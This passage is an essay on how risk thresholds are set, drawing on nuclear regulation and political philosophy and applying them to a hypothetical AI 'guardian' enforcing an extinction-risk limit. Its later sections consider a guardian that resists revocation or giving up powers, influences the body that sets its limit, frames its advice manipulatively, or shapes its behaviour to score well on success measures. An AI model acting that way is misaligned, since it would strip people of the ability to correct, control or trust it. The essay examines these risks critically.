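According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task V.A*, the agency's action plan after Three Mile Island called for a general approach to deciding which risks are acceptable and how to trade safety against cost. The president appoints the NRC's commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In 1981 the NRC sponsored two workshops for people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and it invited public comment on the 1982 draft.

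During the two-year trial of the 1983 version, staff checked whether the goals would have changed a few earlier decisions. Most would have stayed the same, although according to the NRC history, this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The commissioners also barred people from litigating the goals in licensing hearings, so residents could comment on the policy but could not use it to challenge a nearby reactor.

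The day before the second workshop, four critics of the nuclear industry submitted objections to a staff paper. The staff had proposed no more than two deaths a year for each large reactor and less than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. Cochran, MacLean and colleagues (1981), in *Comments on the NRC Office of Policy Evaluation's Discussion Paper*, multiplied these figures by 200 reactors running for 30 years each. They got 12,000 deaths and a 60 percent chance of a large core melt, and called both unacceptable. (An average of 0.6 melts actually means a 45 percent chance of at least one.)

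Cochran and colleagues also complained that the staff had given no reason to think meeting the numbers would achieve the goals stated in words. Only the NRC and the industry could use the computer programs that calculated the risk, so outsiders could not check whether a plant met the numbers. The 1982 draft did not include the limit of two deaths, but it did include the core melt figure, and the NRC's staff still use a version of that figure.

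### What gave the figures their authority

Despite their faults, the two procedures had five things in common that helped people accept the results.

| Condition | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate from law | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| Published reasons | The 1988 document, the comments and the 1992 revision | The 1982 draft, the 1983 trial policy and the 1986 policy |
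| A regulator separate from the duty holder | HSE licensed reactors but did not own them | In 1974 Congress separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it |
| Courts | Judges decide whether a precaution was reasonably practicable | Judges can strike down the NRC's rules |
| Power to revise | HSE can change its guidelines | The commissioners can change their policy |

Courts limit what regulators may do but don't choose the figures themselves. In *Risk and Democracy* (1980), David Bazelon, a federal appeals judge, argued that Congress and the people must make the value choices, while courts make agencies disclose their evidence and keep a full record. The Supreme Court had reversed one of his court's nuclear rulings in 1978 for demanding more procedure than Congress required. But in 1987 the same appeals court struck down the NRC's backfit rule because its wording might have let the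 agency consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule the following year.

Regulator and industry were not fully separate. Employers, along with workers, local councils and the public, had seats on the Health and Safety Commission, which supervised HSE. To protect HSE's independence, the law barred the Commission from telling HSE how to decide a particular licence or prosecution. A minister could still give HSE directions.

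Britain routinely revises its standards. HSE says they change partly because technology improves and, most importantly, because people come to expect more. Operators who want to keep an old reactor running must compare it with modern standards and make any reasonably practicable improvements. Eventually the improvements cost more than the owner will pay, or the regulator requires the plant to close.

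### Measuring a risk and accepting it

In a 1976 article, Chauncey Starr and two colleagues took the view that the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each. An engineer can report that both cause 365 days of disability, but many people would think it worse for one person to lose the whole year. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr held that autocratic governments tend to skip that question and decide more or less automatically by adding up the expected harm.

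Starr himself went beyond measurement by proposing an upper limit for reactors. He could answer that a proposal is not a decision, but the expert who proposes a figure often determines which alternatives other people discuss.

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, grew out of a study for the NRC. It examines three ways to decide how safe is safe enough and finds that each depends on a value judgement. Professional judgement relies on engineers, who know how a dam might fail but have no special knowledge of how much risk the people below it should bear. Inferring limits from the risks people already run, as Starr had done in 1969, assumes that past choices were good. Cost-benefit analysis requires someone to choose which consequences count and how much each is worth.

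Fischhoff and colleagues also argued that people accept options rather than risks as such, and each option carries some risk along with its other costs and benefits. A person might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk from a reactor if the alternative is a dirtier coal plant, but refuse the same risk if a cheap and safer reactor is available. On this view, no level of risk is acceptable in every situation.

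That is awkward for a guardian with a fixed θ. In the earlier example with five levels of intervention, someone might accept a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 to keep an AI from blocking experiments. If better vaccines could cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 without blocking anything, the same person would probably want the lower figure. So people would need to see what each value of θ involved before choosing one, and choose again when the options changed. But a limit that people reconsider in every new situation gives less protection against wishful thinking.

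The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette rejects a rigid division between measuring risk and managing it, and argues that fairness requires the public to have a say in both. The NRC's cancer objective supports her view, because a seemingly technical choice, averaging the risk over 10 miles instead of 50, made the limit stricter.

### Elected bodies have seldom chosen the figures

If representatives are supposed to decide after experts have measured the risk, few of the figures in use were set the right way. For nuclear reactors, experts supplied both the number and the definition of the accidents it counted. Congress required "adequate protection" and left the Atomic Energy Commission to decide what that meant in practice. In 1973 the Commission's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Three years later, Congress asked the Advisory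 Committee on Reactor Safeguards about reactor safety. The committee proposed the same frequency, but defined a serious accident as one comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

The British Parliament likewise put no probability in the 1974 Act. Ministers came closer to choosing a figure when they judged the risk at Canvey Island "just tolerable", but HSE's contractors had already calculated that risk. The Dutch flood standards are an exception because they are written into law.

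It would therefore be unfair to reject a figure for a guardian merely because no parliament chose it. Elected governments let regulators choose the numbers but kept the power to overrule them. Congress can amend the Atomic Energy Act, and a British government can change the framework if voters turn against it. When citizens leave a regulator's figure in place, their inaction gives it some legitimacy because they could have acted. The same would be true of a guardian's figure only if the guardian would obey a change to it.

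### Risking other people's lives

A solo climber accepts the danger by choosing to climb, but someone who lives below a dam has made no such choice. HSE pointed out that most of the benefits may go to people farther away. Shrader-Frechette reports in *Risk and Rationality* that only 10 to 12 percent of Americans would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or hazardous waste facility, so builders would build very few of either if they needed every neighbour's consent.

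A strict rule of consent would also forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights would still count as a violation, and he found no clear threshold. For a guardian, the rule would give each of 8.2 billion people a veto. Anyone who used it would leave everyone else facing the existing danger, to which they had not consented either.

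Contractualists ask for something weaker than consent. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million small inconveniences do not add up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about how this test applies to risk.

One view compares everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Air travel is acceptable on this view because each person on the ground gains more from aircraft than they lose from the tiny chance that one will fall on them. Another view considers the eventual victim and, taken strictly, would forbid flying, because that person's death is a far greater loss than any passenger's inconvenience. But looking only at prospects could justify a lottery that picked one person for a fatal medical experiment,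 as long as everyone's odds improved overall. Johann Frick (2015) therefore requires that a policy also be justifiable to each person at every later stage, including when the lottery's loser must be forced into the laboratory.

The same disagreement would affect how far a guardian could go. Take a woman with 40 years left to live. In the invented example, monitoring removes a yearly extinction risk of 9 in 1,000, which is worth about 131 days of her life for each year it operates:

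0.009 × 40 years = 0.36 years

Moving from blocking to surveillance reduces the risk by only 9 in a million, which is worth about three hours a year. A dissident hiding from a violent government could reasonably say that total surveillance would be worse for her than losing three hours a year. ALARP would average her loss with the losses of people who hardly mind being watched, but a contractualist would consider her loss on its own.

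The contractualist calculation leaves out the 73,800 expected deaths a year that surveillance would prevent across the whole population, which critics consider a reason to reject it. A contractualist who considers the eventual victim would reach the opposite conclusion about surveillance, because if extinction happened, everyone alive would have a greater complaint than the dissident, however unlikely extinction had been. A strict version of that view gives no reason to set θ above zero.

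In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right, with exceptions, not to be exposed to risks by other people. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic endangers pedestrians, for example, but they gain from a system in which they may also drive or receive deliveries. A factory that poisons one village to supply a distant city fails the test even if the total benefits exceed the harm.

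A guardian could meet part of Hansson's condition. If it cut everyone's yearly risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50,000, counting the danger from the guardian itself, everyone would be more likely to survive. Fairness would be harder. Inspections might fall mainly on countries with little influence over the guardian's builders, while those builders kept their own laboratories open. Equal protection from extinction would not make up for that, so applying Hansson's test means checking how the guardian distributes its restrictions as well as how much risk it leaves.

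### Rost's six tests

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines the related question of whether an AI far more capable than people could hold authority over them at all. Rost considers a system much like a guardian, with a limited mandate such as monitoring existential risk. Governments keep all their other powers, and humans can suspend or dissolve the system and must renew its authority from time to time. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job, then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

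| Test | What people would need | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons for its decisions that they can understand and assess | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Effective means of contesting what it does | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Limits that keep it to problems lower levels of government cannot solve | Fails, but better institutions might help |
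| Resilience | A government that still works if the system breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to questions, and penalties | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | The ability to correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

For the first test, Rost separates two obstacles to understanding an AI's reasoning. Researchers may be unable to read it, which better tools could fix, or it may be too difficult for any human to follow even with full access. He expects the second obstacle in a system whose value comes from thinking in ways people cannot. The test of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A kind and careful guardian that nobody could stop would still fail this test.

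Rost's most useful point is that the safeguards might fail together. At a central bank, one can fail while the others still work. The bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor still has to answer to legislators, who can see whether prices are rising, and politicians can appoint a different governor. All of these checks require people who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If nobody can judge a guardian's performance, openness, questioning and penalties all become ineffective at once.

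A threshold would ease part of the problem, because people could choose θ for reasons they understood and published, and the guardian would have no say in it. But someone would still have to judge whether a particular laboratory had to close to keep R(*a*) below θ. If only the guardian could judge that, the decision that directly affected people would be as hard to contest as before.

The figure could also drift, even if each step were democratic. Rost warns that legislatures might keep giving a successful system more to do, and that emergencies would justify further exceptions. Suppose voters start with θ at 1 in 10,000 and halve it after each of eight frightening incidents. θ would then be about 1 in 2.6 million, which in the invented example takes the guardian from inspection to control of all research.

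One objection is that Rost built the failures into the tests by taking them from democratic theories that require citizens to understand their rulers, then applying them to a system he had defined as beyond human understanding. He answers that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. That makes them reasonable tests of human government, but a critic could still say that an AI should be judged by its results. Rost takes that argument seriously and replies that people would need an independent way to assess the results. This is especially difficult for a guardian because it aims for nothing to happen, and a useless guardian might produce the same result for a century.

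### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato argued in the *Republic* that the wisest should rule, and he called such rulers guardians. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern reply in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that guardians would need to know what is good for people, know how to achieve it, and be virtuous enough to do it. No identifiable group of humans has met these requirements. In the earlier book, he worried that Americans had already handed their nuclear strategy to a small group of experts without really deciding to.

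Rost notes that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human ruler could have. But Dahl also argued that nearly every important policy involves trading one good against another and deciding how much risk to run, and that technical expertise does not settle such questions. Choosing θ is a decision of this kind. Even an AI that knew every probability would have to decide how much freedom is worth giving up to lower a risk by 9 in a million.

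A defender of guardianship could reply that an AI might understand ethics better than people do, just as it might understand physics better. If such trade-offs have correct answers, people's inability to find them is a poor reason to stop an AI from trying. Dahl answered partly that people develop morally by governing themselves, and would lose that opportunity even under a ruler who made no mistakes. This is a reason to accept some worse decisions, but it is less persuasive when a worse decision could kill everyone.

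Dahl accepted delegation but opposed giving up the final say. Patients follow doctors' advice because they know less about medicine, but they can change doctors or refuse treatment. By this standard, a guardian that worked to a risk threshold set by humans would be closer to a doctor than to one of Plato's rulers, for as long as humans could actually revoke its mandate.

### Acting for every country and for people not yet born

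Even for reactors, there is no common worldwide risk limit. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which countries negotiated after Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, sets no numerical limit and relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. Finland can therefore demand safer new reactors than the United States does. Countries could not choose different values of θ in the same way, because extinction would kill everyone in every country.

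The rule for combining their preferences would matter a lot. Suppose three countries want limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

| Rule | Resulting θ |
|---|---|
| Average the three figures | About 1 in 2,700 |
| Take the middle figure | 1 in 10,000 |
| Let any country insist on its own stricter figure | 1 in 1 million |

People in poor countries might reasonably prefer a looser limit than people in rich ones if the guardian's restrictions slowed the economic growth that would save their children from ordinary diseases. Counting votes by country would also give a different answer from counting them by person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion.

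The UN Security Council comes closest to having the legal power to bind every state. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws to keep terrorists and other private groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. Some governments objected that 15 members were legislating for the whole world, and any of the five permanent members could have blocked the measure. The night-watchman proposal has the same weakness, because a few major powers would choose for everyone else.

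People not yet born can't vote. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2007, and Wales has had one since 2016. Such an official can remind ministers that future people will need clean water and a stable climate, but would find it harder to say what θ those people would want. They need humanity to survive, which favours a low θ, but they would also live under the restrictions it required. Representing them fairly would involve protecting their power to change θ.

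### Changing the figure later

HSE could revise its limits because only people and laws enforced them. A guardian might have θ built into its goals, and an inhibition against changing those goals, like the AI Nanny's, would protect θ even if it was badly chosen. Designers could instead tell the guardian to meet whatever figure an authorised body had most recently set, but then it might be easier for the guardian to influence the body than to reduce the risk.

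If people lowered θ, the guardian would have to do more, and they could see whether it did. But raising θ would require the guardian to give up powers it already had while believing that the world would become more dangerous.

Rost uses the Roman dictatorship to show when powerful agents step down. The Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost argues that the system worked while a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans and they could punish him for staying on. People might be unable to constrain a guardian this way, so its willingness to give up power would have to come from its design.

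Requiring unanimity to revise the threshold would tend to preserve the first figure, even if nearly everyone came to regret it. If five powers must all agree to a change, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the change passes 59 percent of the time. With 193 states and a 99 percent chance for each, it passes only 14 percent of the time. If the mandate instead expired unless all states renewed it, one government could end everyone's protection or demand favours for its vote.

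### A guardian that advises on its own limit

By the time people wanted to revise θ, the guardian would probably know more than anyone about the dangers and about what each value would involve, so it would be natural to ask it for advice. Regulators also listen to the industries they regulate. The Atomic Industrial Forum, for example, proposed its own limit for American reactors, but the NRC could compare that proposal with figures from an independent committee and with objections from Cochran and colleagues. People might have no other competent source to compare with the guardian's advice.

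The guardian could influence the choice without saying anything false. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 is also about 1 percent a century, or an average of 820,000 deaths a year, and people might well choose differently depending on which description they heard. The guardian could also affect the result through the options it listed. As Fischhoff and colleagues point out, people accept options rather than risks in isolation, so a figure looks better or worse depending on the alternatives.

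Overseers could reduce this influence by choosing the first θ before they switched the guardian on, using estimates made by people. Later, they could require it to describe every risk in several ways, answer questions without recommending a figure, and supply evidence that outsiders could inspect. Starr's division of labour would then apply to the guardian as it does to a human engineer. Going by Shrader-Frechette's argument, though, the guardian's measurements would still contain judgements about what to count.

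Rost describes a problem with judging the advice by how well earlier advice turned out. People would need a measure of success, and the guardian might be the only party able to tell whether that measure still matched what they cared about. It might also be able to predict how they would use the measure and shape its behaviour to score well. People could avoid this problem only where they could see for themselves that something had gone wrong, such as when the guardian had missed a disease outbreak or closed a harmless laboratory.

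### The threshold nobody states

Without a stated figure for a guardian, people would still live with some level of risk, as they did with the early American reactors, but nobody would have chosen it openly. Supporters of explicit figures make this argument about AI companies, and it is also the best reply to these objections to setting a figure for a guardian.

Spending decisions also imply a figure. Suppose governments turn down a £1 billion programme that would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, the programme would prevent 8,200 deaths on average, at about £122,000 each. That is roughly a sixteenth of what the British Treasury would pay to prevent a death. The governments may have had a good reason, such as doubt about the estimate or concern for people's freedom. Unless they state it, voters cannot tell whether they considered the programme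 carefully or neglected it.

A guardian without an explicit θ would still behave as though it had one. If its designers told it to balance safety against liberty, the weights they gave each would determine the level of risk at which it stopped. They might not know that level themselves until the guardian reached it. Publishing θ would at least let people object beforehand.

This is a strong argument against secrecy, but it doesn't give anyone the right to choose for everybody else. It also equates a risk that arises from many people's separate decisions with a limit that one powerful system enforces. Governments that now run a 1 in 1,000 risk through neglect can fund more research or sign a treaty, and voters can replace them if they don't. Once a guardian enforced a published figure, people could change course in these ways only if the guardian allowed it.
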